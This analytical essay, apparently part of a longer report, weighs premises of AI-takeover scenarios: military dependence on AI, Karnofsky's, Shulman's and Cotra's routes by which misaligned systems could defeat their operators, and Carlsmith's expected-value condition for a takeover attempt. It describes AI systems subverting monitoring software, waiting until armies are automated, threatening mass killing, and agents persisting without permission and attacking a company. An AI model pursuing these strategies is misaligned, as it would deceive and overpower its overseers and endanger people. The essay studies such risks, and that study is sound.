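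Defenders also have options other than using more AI. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between pilots and drones, which is a standard reason to let drones decide for themselves, and some firms are working on that. But Ukrainian units have also connected a growing number of drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables, which are immune to radio jamming and are a cheaper way to keep a person in charge. This is one example, and cables will not help much against an attack too fast for any pilot, but it weakens the idea that more AI is the only answer to each threat from AI.

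Others expect the outcome Cotra describes to arrive more slowly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre argued that the demand for speed would eventually push people out of military decisions, until fighting moved faster than people could think. He called this a "battlefield singularity" and expected it to take decades, which would give governments many chances to notice what they were giving up.

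Governments may have motives besides speed for automating their forces. An article in War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that authoritarian rulers may want automated forces because soldiers can turn on the ruler, while machines would keep control at the centre. It also predicts that a shortage of people will push such governments towards AI. The article describes incentives and does not show that any regime has replaced its soldiers. A regime that did so would remove the people who might refuse a bad order, including one from a misaligned system. Steckler's evidence mainly concerns the United States, so it provides little information about such a regime.

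### Two million troops and a great many machines

Steckler (2026) responds to the dependence argument in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He accepts that badly controlled AI is dangerous, particularly in military hands, but he doubts that geopolitical pressure will suddenly make the US armed forces rely on AI so heavily that they cannot go back.

Steckler begins his case with the size of the US military, which has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships, tens of thousands of tactical vehicles and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is physically secured, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and was personally responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters,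 drones, vehicles and guns. He says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

Before AI systems could take over an arsenal of this kind, the armed forces would have to get rid of much of it and buy replacements that barely exist. Armed forces replace equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. In 1986 the Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft, which was still flying nearly 40 years later.

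This is a good argument against any story in which AI systems seize most existing weapons within a few years. It also implies that the armed forces do well on the execution part of the three-part test of effective control. A helicopter crew that can fly, navigate and shoot without AI can carry out an order without it.

Human soldiers could have much less control over information than over weapons. A crew needs to know where to go, whom to shoot at and whether an order is genuine. If AI systems supplied the intelligence, planned the missions and ran the supply of fuel and spare parts, two million soldiers could remain at their posts and still be badly placed to act against those systems. Counting tanks does not show how far armed forces have come to rely on AI for this work. Soldiers can still talk to each other, observe their surroundings and improvise, and armies train for the loss of their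 communications. How long they could fight that way is a separate question from whether they control the weapons.

Replacement cycles also measure only how quickly hardware changes. An AI system introduced through software can spread through a force in months, even if the force's hardware lasts for half a century. Maven, for example, sped up work that staff were already doing and did not require new aircraft to carry out the strikes.

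### Why the Pentagon is slow

Steckler's Carnegie study explains the slowness in more detail, mostly using the example of autonomous drones. It sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. Steckler also wrote the sceptical essay, so the study does not independently confirm it.

Technical problems are the first obstacle to handing military tasks to AI. The best object-recognition models that fit on a small device perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about an unfamiliar scene run far too slowly on a drone for battle. War also provides much less training data than city driving, and the enemy tries to deceive the machine. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Larger aircraft can carry better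 sensors and computers, so Steckler expects them to operate autonomously and well sooner than the cheap drones that dominate in Ukraine.

The military's own organisation can also slow adoption. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative, promising thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them one model that had performed poorly in Ukraine. Officials who worked on the programme blamed borrowed funds, old contracting rules and divided responsibility. Earlier, the Army had spent over a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones that could not keep up with them, and some units deployed without the drones.

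In that episode, the Army was slow both to learn how to use drones well and to give up a bad programme. Steckler attributes this to a culture that rewards persistence and has few channels for junior officers to report failure. An institution with those habits may adopt AI late and then keep it longer than it should.

Commanders can also refuse to adopt AI. A defence official told Steckler that during fighting with Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. This is a small case, but it matters because software updates could bring AI onto existing ships long before those ships are replaced.

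Most of these obstacles would weaken in a war for survival. Steckler expects political resistance to fall early, bureaucracy to speed up as it does, and military culture to change once the harm from old methods became clear. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve unmanned systems, and cut that to as little as two weeks. Industrial problems would last longer, because shortages of batteries, rare earth minerals and chips can't be fixed by decree. Software-only systems avoid much of this, although they still need data centres, testing and people who trust them.

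Ukraine is the strongest evidence that pressure alone will not remove people from war. It has been fighting for its existence, has strong reasons to spare its soldiers and tests new weapons quickly, yet it keeps recruiting drone pilots. According to Steckler, this is because people still outperform the available autonomous systems. Ukraine's experience therefore shows that armies will not delegate to machines that do the job worse, but they might delegate to machines that do it better, and AI has been improving quickly.

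Steckler's two pieces also conflict slightly. In the essay, slow adoption helps protect people from a takeover. In the Carnegie study, he urges the Pentagon to overcome many of the obstacles that slow adoption, because he fears the United States would otherwise be unprepared for a major war. He would keep rigorous testing and human authority over force. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon can remove the obstacles he dislikes while keeping these safeguards. In 2025 it cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent.

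### Signs of faster adoption

Khursheed and Turner take the opposite view in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (August 2026), a post that Steckler cites as a summary of such scenarios. In the most common scenario, armed forces give AI systems control of weapons, and the systems then use those weapons against those forces. This depends on armed forces buying autonomous weapons in large numbers, and some recent decisions in Washington suggest that the United States may do so.

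In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' separate drone efforts under a single headquarters. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise the command, but according to the memo the secretary could delegate existing powers if no law is passed in time. In June a Senate committee had already recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

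Setting a date in a memo does not ensure that a force will be fielded by then, as Replicator showed. The new command's mission is also to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems, which may be remotely piloted rather than autonomous. Still, the command would give autonomous weapons a senior officer with a budget and a career interest in their success. Steckler's account of why drones failed in Army aviation largely describes an institution where no one had that role for drones.

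According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also directs national security agencies to rapidly adopt the most advanced AI models from several vendors. It asks for systems that people can steer and control, with clear lines of accountability. Contracts must also prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). A government has an obvious reason not to let a company switch off its defences, but the condition could keep a vendor from quickly stopping a misbehaving system if approval is slow.

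Armed forces can field some hardware quickly too. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a contract for a cheap attack drone in the summer of 2025, and US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. The firm succeeded partly because it copied an Iranian design. This case is harder to dismiss as enthusiasm because Steckler himself reports it, along with Maven's.

Past delays may also be a poor guide to how quickly armed forces will adopt AI. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, contrasts AI with technologies such as laser-guided bombs and early networks for managing naval battles, which worked years before the armed forces made them central. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, is more cautious. It reports that the Pentagon spent 18 months removing barriers to adoption that did not depend on legislation, but says that without more trained people, infrastructure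 and policy, AI use would stay confined to "a handful of early-adopter offices". That seems a fair description of late 2026, since a few offices have moved very fast but most of the force has not.

### What the rules require

US policy on autonomous weapons goes back to a Pentagon directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

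So the rule lets commanders decide how much human judgement a weapon needs, without requiring a person to approve each shot, and they can decide differently under pressure. Steckler calls the limits that oversight places on speed "highly flexible". He writes that pilots of armed aircraft report waiting about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, although the same basic law of war applied in both cases.

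The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to be more specific in a draft defence bill that it finished in June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that weapons would have to allow human supervision, give controllers adequate monitoring data, record how they selected targets, and include a way to stop them and a fail-safe that permits manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep a record of failures and near misses. The draft would forbid any use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not forbid its use in choosing nuclear targets.

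These terms cover information and execution, two parts of the test of effective control, quite well. Monitoring data and target records help with information, as long as they do not all come from the system under suspicion, and the means of stopping that system help with execution. The terms do less to ensure an alternative. A commander may be free to switch off an autonomous air defence and still have nothing else that can stop the next missile. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the testing office that would have to check the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

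Rules about weapons also leave most of an army's work untouched. They apply to the use of force, and much less to the software that sorts intelligence, schedules repairs or decides which message reaches a general first. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, recommends this division. Systems that gather intelligence and classify sensor data could have more latitude, while a person would have to evaluate and approve the choice of a target and the attack on it. This is a sensible way to prevent a machine from killing the wrong person, but it offers less protection against a misaligned system, which could influence an attack through the intelligence that the approving officer reads.

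### What is likely to go first and last

Institutions are likely to delegate first where the work is digital, people can easily undo mistakes, and AI already does the job well. Coding, routine research, document handling and sorting intelligence all fit, and the change has largely begun in coding and intelligence. Fixing software vulnerabilities should follow closely, since defenders have to keep up with attackers. In armed forces, defence against missiles and drones will probably remain the leading candidate for action without human approval, because waiting for a person may mean being hit.

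Humans will probably keep approving targets for some time, at least in the United States, but this is also where their control could most easily become nominal. The time an officer spends reviewing a target could fall from six minutes to one without any change in the law. Mission planning, supply and the direction of large groups of drones could pass to AI next. That could happen within years if the technology improves and a major war breaks out, or take decades if neither happens.

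Armed forces will probably be slowest to hand over work that involves holding ground, guarding bases and maintaining old machines, because it needs many people in many places. Governments have the strongest reasons to keep making the decisions to go to war or launch nuclear weapons themselves, and these decisions are so rare that automating them would save little labour. But leaders could still make these decisions without having an independent view of the facts any longer.

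Christiano's full picture, in which AI systems would fight any war that broke out, therefore goes well beyond the evidence of late 2026. There is much better support for a narrower version of the first premise, that armed forces can come to depend on AI for information and speed while people still drive the tanks. Steckler's two million troops would then be a serious obstacle to a takeover, provided they could find out that one was happening.

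## What AI systems would need to defeat their operators

The third premise is that AI systems acting together could defeat the people who tried to stop them. Whether they could depends on what winning would take, since soldiers who can fight without AI are an obstacle to a takeover only if the systems have to fight them. To test this premise separately, this section assumes that the systems want power and can coordinate, although both are open to doubt.

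Writers use "defeat" in different senses. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) uses it to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. A takeover requires less, because AI systems could leave most people alone and still hold power that nobody could take back.

### What success would require

AI systems that tried to take power from their operators would need:

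- access to systems that society cannot do without, such as data centres, power grids and military networks
- enough secrecy to prepare before anyone stops them, or enough speed to finish before anyone can respond
- armed force, or some way to keep existing armed forces from acting
- electricity, chips and repairs that do not depend on people being willing to provide them.

Great intelligence does not guarantee that an AI system could defeat its operators. Sienicki and Sienicki list access and persistence as conditions separate from capability. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates seeking power from getting it. An AI system that easily beats the best human worker may still lose to the best human organisations, which would have AI systems of their own. Carlsmith also points out that some preparations are hard to hide, because developing and manufacturing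 weapons can require laboratories, workers and large buildings. A single chip factory costs billions of dollars.

These requirements can partly replace one another. AI systems with overwhelming force would have little need for secrecy. As long as nobody suspected them, they would not yet need force or their own supplies, because people who believe that a data centre is working for them will go on repairing it and paying its electricity bill. Once people knew what was happening, an independent supply would become essential. Even AI systems that had won every battle would not stay in power for long if they could not replace a failed electrical transformer.

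### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could take over if there were enough of them, even if none were as capable as Bostrom's single machine. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

Karnofsky bases his estimate of how many AI copies could run on a report in which Cotra forecast AI progress from the computing power it might need. He imagines that around 2036 a company trains the first AI system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The same amount of computing could then run copies for a total of 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.2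 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year each.

The copies of the AI system would number over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could also earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

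The estimate of 300 million copies is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure with the same training run would give 30 million copies. But Karnofsky notes that using her central assumptions throughout, which put such a system later than 2036, would have given a higher result than his own. A copy can also work all 8,760 hours in a year, more than four times as many as a full-time employee. The argument does not depend on an exact number, since even 30 million tireless experts would be a formidable opponent.

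Even 300 million AI systems working remotely could not do physical work such as guarding a gate or changing a fuse. They could design a weapon quickly, but it would still have to be built and tested, and some tests take months regardless of how many systems work on them. Karnofsky accepts that the systems would be vulnerable at first, because people who saw the threat could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. He therefore thinks the systems would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. They might get it through human allies, by misleading a company about what its servers were doing, or by defending territory with military equipment they already operated. Once the headquarters was strong enough, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries today.

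The headquarters is the weakest part of Karnofsky's argument. Large numbers of AI systems would help with research and earning money, but every building, delivery and human recruit would give somebody a chance to notice. His best answer is that people would do most of the work themselves, because it would be profitable to run huge numbers of AI systems and connect them to robots and weapons. In that case, his argument depends heavily on the first premise.

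He also considers a world in which cautious people run very few advanced AI systems. He thinks this could be even more dangerous in one respect, because a single escaped system would find plenty of computing power and few competitors for it. People who limited AI for safety would therefore have to control unused hardware as well as the official copies.

Many people expect the AI systems of different companies and governments to balance one another, but Karnofsky argues that this would not help if the systems shared an interest in defeating people and were willing to cooperate, which is the fifth premise. Like others, he expects some warning signs, but he notes that revolutions have them too, and people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

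### Shulman's order of events

The researcher Carl Shulman gave a more detailed account in a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He thinks people could lose to AI systems long before the systems took control of any weapons. The tools for training, inspecting and restricting AI systems are all software. If AI systems gained control of that software, their operators would keep receiving reassuring reports and might not know that anything had changed.

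If the AI systems are prepared to wait, they keep doing good work while people build robots, factories and automated armed forces, supplying both the weapons for a takeover and the industry that maintains them. Shulman thinks distrust between the great powers could make this buildup happen quickly. A country with a lead of a year or two can postpone building a dangerous robot army, but one with a close rival may feel that it has to go ahead. Eventually, a government's largely automated military disobeys an order.

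AI systems might also act early if they expected newer models to replace them or feared discovery. They would then have no robot army, so they would have to rely on methods that require more knowledge than equipment. Shulman mentions stealing money, but says tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a national-scale military. He gives more emphasis to threats of mass killing, which could make governments as reluctant to destroy data centres as they are to attack a nuclear power. The systems could combine threats with offers, such as trading advanced technology for land and workers with a country that had fallen behind its rivals.

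Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help AI systems build robots. Shulman replied that each government might fear that another would agree. He also pointed to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local peoples who resented Aztec rule did most of the fighting and were later subjugated themselves. The conquest shows that a small force with better technology can win by exploiting its opponents' divisions. But the Spanish also had their own soldiers to march and hold ground. AI systems without robots would need allies to do this, and those allies could change their minds.

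Patel also asked why the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted American forces with far better technology. Shulman thought the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but legal and ethical limits kept them from suppressing an insurgency. AI systems might not observe such limits, and they could watch people through billions of phones. This is a fair reply about how AI systems could hold on to power, but it assumes they already control the territory, so it does not help show how they would win it.

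Shulman himself stresses that supply is a limit, since making chips takes enormous supply chains. To survive without people, AI systems would need either very large facilities or manufacturing technology much more advanced than today's. An early attempt is therefore much less promising than a patient one, which would require people to keep building for years without discovering that they have lost control.

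Shulman defends this sort of storytelling by saying that if an event is likely, sketching plausible ways it could happen should not be very hard. That is a reasonable test of whether a takeover is possible, but plausible stories do not show how probable any of them is.

### Cotra's sequence

In August 2026, Cotra proposed a sequence of steps toward an AI takeover that begins inside a single AI company. She had helped investigate an incident that July in which AI agents OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In her sequence, a group of agents first keeps itself running on the AI company's computers without permission. It then draws in newer, more capable models, tries to make them serve its interests, and weakens the company's security and monitoring. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to these models, until the group controls the company's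 operations and AI development. By then, governments and armed forces may fully depend on the company's systems, and the group could seize hard power.

Cotra thought agents would probably be able to take the first of these steps within six months. Some readers took her to mean a takeover could happen that soon, and she later added an explanation.

Her sequence solves two of the problems in Karnofsky's. The systems do not need a separate headquarters, because the company serves as one and its staff keep buying chips and paying for electricity. They also do not have to create their successors by themselves, since building better models is the company's business. But the newer models have to take the group's side, and the company has to overlook the group long enough to hand over most of its work. The final step requires armed forces that depend more on AI than any did in late 2026.

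Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen is more worried about people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. Even if Amodei is right, control of the internet would give AI systems access and perhaps secrecy, but not force, because most of the weapons Steckler counted are not connected to it.

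### Three ways to get hard power

Steckler quotes the end of Cotra's sequence as an example of the view he rejects. He thinks AI systems would need some combination of taking over existing weapons, building their own, and inducing armed forces not to fight.

Armed forces replace old equipment slowly, which is one obstacle to an AI system taking over existing weapons, and even the newer equipment needs people. According to Steckler, most of the drones that armed forces describe as "AI-enabled" use narrow AI, built for a particular job, instead of general-purpose models. A small drone needs a pilot and someone to switch it on by hand, and crews load larger attack drones onto catapults. An AI system that controlled the software would therefore still need soldiers to cooperate before every flight. This protection would weaken if armed forces bought machines that could launch, refuel and rearm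 without help.

RAND, an American research organisation, warns that a software update might one day be enough to put millions of civilian robots under a hostile AI's control. It is concerned about robots that move well, handle objects skilfully and have enough computing power to run advanced AI. RAND also judges that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing good security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

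AI can also influence armed forces that keep full control of their weapons. Marcus (2026), in *The real reason Trump is standing behind AI*, quotes a CNN reporter's account of how the US military rushed to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an AI-assisted intelligence report. Officers believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, but the AI had made this up. The reporter wrote that the mistake "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to pay attention to a real one.

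Nobody has suggested that the AI in this case was pursuing aims of its own. The incident is evidence that false information can lead an armed force to act even when humans control all its weapons. But people discovered the error, and tricking a navy into sending a warship after a suspicious vessel is much easier than tricking it into staying in port while AI systems take over the country. Misleading information could help AI systems gain time or set countries against each other, but it would not give them lasting control of a fleet.

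AI systems that wanted to build their own arsenal could set up automated factories, capture existing ones or persuade people to do the manufacturing. This would be slow and conspicuous. Steckler expects that overcoming physical bottlenecks would take substantial time, during which the world would become more alert to the danger. A contribution to the online discussion *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that a country controlled by AI would be most vulnerable to outside attack while it was building its robots.

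Faster science might reduce how much AI systems would have to build. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced by about a century, before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. Those submarines deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find. Shulman also thinks that AI could locate hidden submarines and mobile missiles by analysing sensor data better. An attacker with this ability might neutralise an arsenal without matching its size. OpenAI's example is a thought experiment, though, and someone would still have to put the sensors in the sea and have weapons ready to strike the submarines they detected.

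The most plausible way for AI systems to get a new arsenal is therefore Shulman's patient scenario, in which governments build it and believe it is theirs. Steckler's evidence of slow procurement counts against this happening soon, but less so against it happening over several decades, particularly if a war removed some of the barriers he describes in his study of AI in the US military.

The remaining approach is to stop armed forces from fighting. AI systems could threaten or persuade political and military leaders to order their forces to stand down, or they could control something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that resistance seemed too risky. Steckler points out that subordinates would also have to comply with such an order. Officers might well refuse to surrender to a machine, and might suspect that the order was fake. The world also has many armed forces, so if AI systems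 subdued one country first, the others would have time to prepare.

Patel asked whether a government would accept terrible losses rather than give up power. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true. Many leaders would probably hesitate. But a threat to kill most of humanity is not very credible if it would also kill the people who run the power stations that the AI systems need. Shulman thinks the threat would be much more serious if the AI systems had facilities that could rebuild industry without people, since the systems might not care about losing individual copies of themselves. So this approach depends on supplies as much as the other two do.

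People who wanted to seize power for themselves would have an easier time than a misaligned AI system, because they would begin with legal authority and human followers that the system would have to acquire. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the leaders of AI companies, heads of state or military officials could use advanced AI to stage a coup, partly because an AI workforce might be loyal to them alone. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. That would also make it harder for one misaligned model to control all of those systems, unless the providers' models failed for the same reason.

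### Whether AI systems would need to use force

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano suggested that military leaders might issue an order and find it ignored. Shulman objected in an online exchange that such language misled readers. A journalist had read the essay as describing people becoming irrelevant without robot armies taking over. Shulman thought the story did end with armies, because misaligned AI systems would eventually control or create forces that people could not overcome even if they united.

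Christiano agreed that there had been a misunderstanding and that robot armies were important, but he still thought the ignored order was an accurate description. He expected people to lose before AI systems could beat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to fail. He also worried that talk of robot armies draws attention to the end of the process, when it is much too late to act. Shulman accepted that AI systems could act earlier because humanity is not united, but he maintained that people understand the result better if they are told that AI would control the means of coercion.

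AI systems can defeat their operators by disobedience alone only to the extent that people have already given up military force that doesn't depend on AI. Suppose a general orders a fleet of autonomous drones to return to base and they ignore the order. If the army also has soldiers and weapons that work without AI, the general has lost the drones and may have to fight them. If the drones are the whole army, the general has no way to enforce the order, and the drones may never need to fire.

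Steckler's soldiers therefore matter even if a war never starts. As long as they can act without AI, people can still respond with force when an AI system ignores an order. But weapons cannot fully make up for the lack of a fallback if the data centre they would destroy also runs the hospitals.

Shulman also imagined AI systems taking over some countries but not others. For example, the United States and China might lose control of their AI systems and automated armies while Japan kept control of its own. Countries that kept control might be able to protect themselves for a long time.

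### Ability and reliability in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. By the summer, hundreds of agents had worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, though successfully attacking a company is still very far from defeating a state. The evaluation group METR also published a *Frontier Risk Report* on the most advanced systems in 2026.

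To defeat its operators, an AI system would need to be reliable as well as capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) borrows four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation, where failures can kill: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A consistent agent behaves the same way each time in the same conditions, and a robust one copes when conditions change. A predictable agent can recognise when it is likely to fail, and a safe one does limited harm when it does. The paper concludes that making AI systems more capable does not automatically make them more reliable.

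A long secret plan would be unusually sensitive to errors. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Agents can check their work and try again, so most mistakes would not end the plan, but one that revealed it might. The risk of exposure also grows with the number of agents. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the plan in a given week, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 per cent, and with hundreds of millions of copies exposure would be close to certain.

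Somebody would still have to notice the mistake and understand what it meant. Karnofsky expects AI systems to cause scattered incidents, and people to keep using them because each incident looks like an ordinary fault. Unreliable AI could make this more likely, since people who see many harmless errors may dismiss a harmful one. As far as anyone knows, the false report about the Chinese ship was the familiar kind of AI mistake it appeared to be.

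The unreliability of AI systems like those of 2026 gives people some protection, especially against plans that must stay secret for a long time. This protection would shrink as agents became more reliable. Companies are unlikely to preserve it deliberately, because they have a strong commercial interest in making agents reliable.

### The objection that too many things have to go wrong

Steckler argues that the worst scenarios are improbable because they require so many unlikely events to occur together, though he does not claim that any single obstacle is insurmountable. Carlsmith's report contains the best-known attempt to quantify this kind of argument. He estimated the chance that by 2070 misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which he defines roughly as a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's future prospects. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones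 had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
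| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in ways that have a large impact | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith stressed that these were rough personal judgements, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent. Treating the first two steps as certain, perhaps because of the progress in AI since 2021, would alone raise the original total to about 10 per cent.

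Only the fifth step of Carlsmith's argument concerns whether AI systems would win. He thought this outcome less likely than not because he expected people to respond to smaller failures first. They might recall products, pass laws or agree internationally to ban certain systems, much as accidents led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power. He thought such responses could fail if AI improved too fast for people to learn from their mistakes, or if careful companies and governments fell behind careless ones.

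Carlsmith's steps are linked, as the six premises are, so multiplying their probabilities is sound only if each probability takes full account of the earlier steps, which people find hard to do. If AI systems had to overcome five independent obstacles, with a 30 per cent chance for each, their chance of overcoming all five would be about 0.2 per cent. But a system that could overcome one obstacle would probably be good at overcoming others, and a government careless enough to let AI run its intelligence services might also let it plan the army's supplies. If success with the first obstacle raised the chance for each of the other four to 70 per cent, the overall chance would be about 7 per cent, or 30 times as high.

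AI systems could also take power in more than one way. Three independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would give a 14 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But Steckler's three routes are not independent, because all of them eventually need supplies that people cannot cut off. If AI systems could not get those supplies, having three routes would help them very little. Shared causes make each route more likely to succeed than simple multiplication suggests, but they also make having several routes less useful. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise against multiplying one set of factors for every kind of catastrophe. They recommend that researchers examine each route separately and then look for weaknesses that several share.

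In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued that breaking the risk into steps may bias readers towards low estimates. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, but one could instead ask what would have to happen for humanity to reach a state in which such a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. If that took five things, and each had a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of getting all five would be 59 per cent. Lifland compared this to a concern of Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that there may be many ways to fail and few to succeed. A long list of steps does not by itself make a catastrophe improbable, since one can also write a long list of steps for avoiding it. But missing one of the five things would not always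 lead to a catastrophe, so the remaining 41 per cent is not an estimate of the risk.

The case against the third premise is strongest for the next few years. AI systems would have to gain control of armed forces that still need people to launch, fuel and repair most of their weapons, and then keep their own power stations and chip factories running. These obstacles could become much smaller over several decades, mainly because people would have automated armies and industry and let the manual alternatives decay. An AI system that understood this would have good reason to behave well until then.

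## When an AI system would gain by turning on its operators

The fourth premise is that AI systems would gain by turning on their operators, judged by the aims the systems actually pursue. A system that would gain nothing by winning has no reason to try at all, whereas one that might win in twenty years has a reason to wait. Carlsmith estimated how likely a catastrophe was in his 2021 report, and he has a separate framework for judging when an attempt would be a rational choice for a particular system.

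Only what Carlsmith calls the dangerous type of system could choose to turn on its operators. Such a system plans, recognizes where power would be useful, and has goals far enough in the future for power to help. Taking over the world would not help a system that has five minutes to fetch a coffee if the takeover would take longer than that. The system would also have to keep to a long plan, which people often fail to do, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day.

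Companies will probably deliberately build AI systems that plan, follow through and care about outcomes, since an assistant needs to do all three to run a business. Carlsmith finds it less clear that these systems would care about the distant future. Training a system to make money over the next year gives it a reason to care about that year, but not obviously about the next million years.

A system with all these traits still needs incentives that favour attempting a takeover. Carlsmith lists five factors: how well the system would do without taking over, how much it would value success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, how bad failure would be, and how likely it is to succeed.

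The classic argument, which Carlsmith finds in Bostrom and in Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, depends almost entirely on the last factor. It assumes that some systems will be able to take over very easily, by many routes and with almost no risk. Such a system would have reason to take over even if its only unmet wish were trivial. In an example Carlsmith takes from Bostrom, a system whose task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. Prohibitions do not help much, because a system averse to one route can use another. Carlsmith argues that all of this changes once takeover is hard. A system with a 60 per cent chance of winning has to consider what would happen if it lost, and if it has only two or three routes, an aversion to deceiving people might block all of them.

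### The condition for an attempt

The trade-off fits in one inequality. Let S be the value of a successful takeover by the system's own standards, F the value of a failed attempt, C the value of continuing to cooperate, and p the chance of success. An attempt is worth p × S + (1 − p) × F on average, so the system gains by trying only if

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

Provided that S is greater than F, this is the same as

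p > (C − F) / (S − F)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which measures where the value of cooperation falls between the values of failure and success. If success is worth 100, cooperation 40 and failure 0, the threshold is 40 per cent, so a system with a 30 per cent chance of success does better by cooperating.

| Case | S | C | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
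| Cooperation is worth more | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Failure is worse | 100 | 40 | −100 | 70% |
| Both changes | 100 | 70 | −100 | 85% |

If success is certain, p equals 1 and the condition reduces to S > C. This is a simple form of the classic argument that a system already getting 99 points out of 100 by cooperating would still gain by seizing the last one. But if failure is worth 0, the same system needs a chance of success above 99 per cent, so a small doubt is enough to keep it cooperating.

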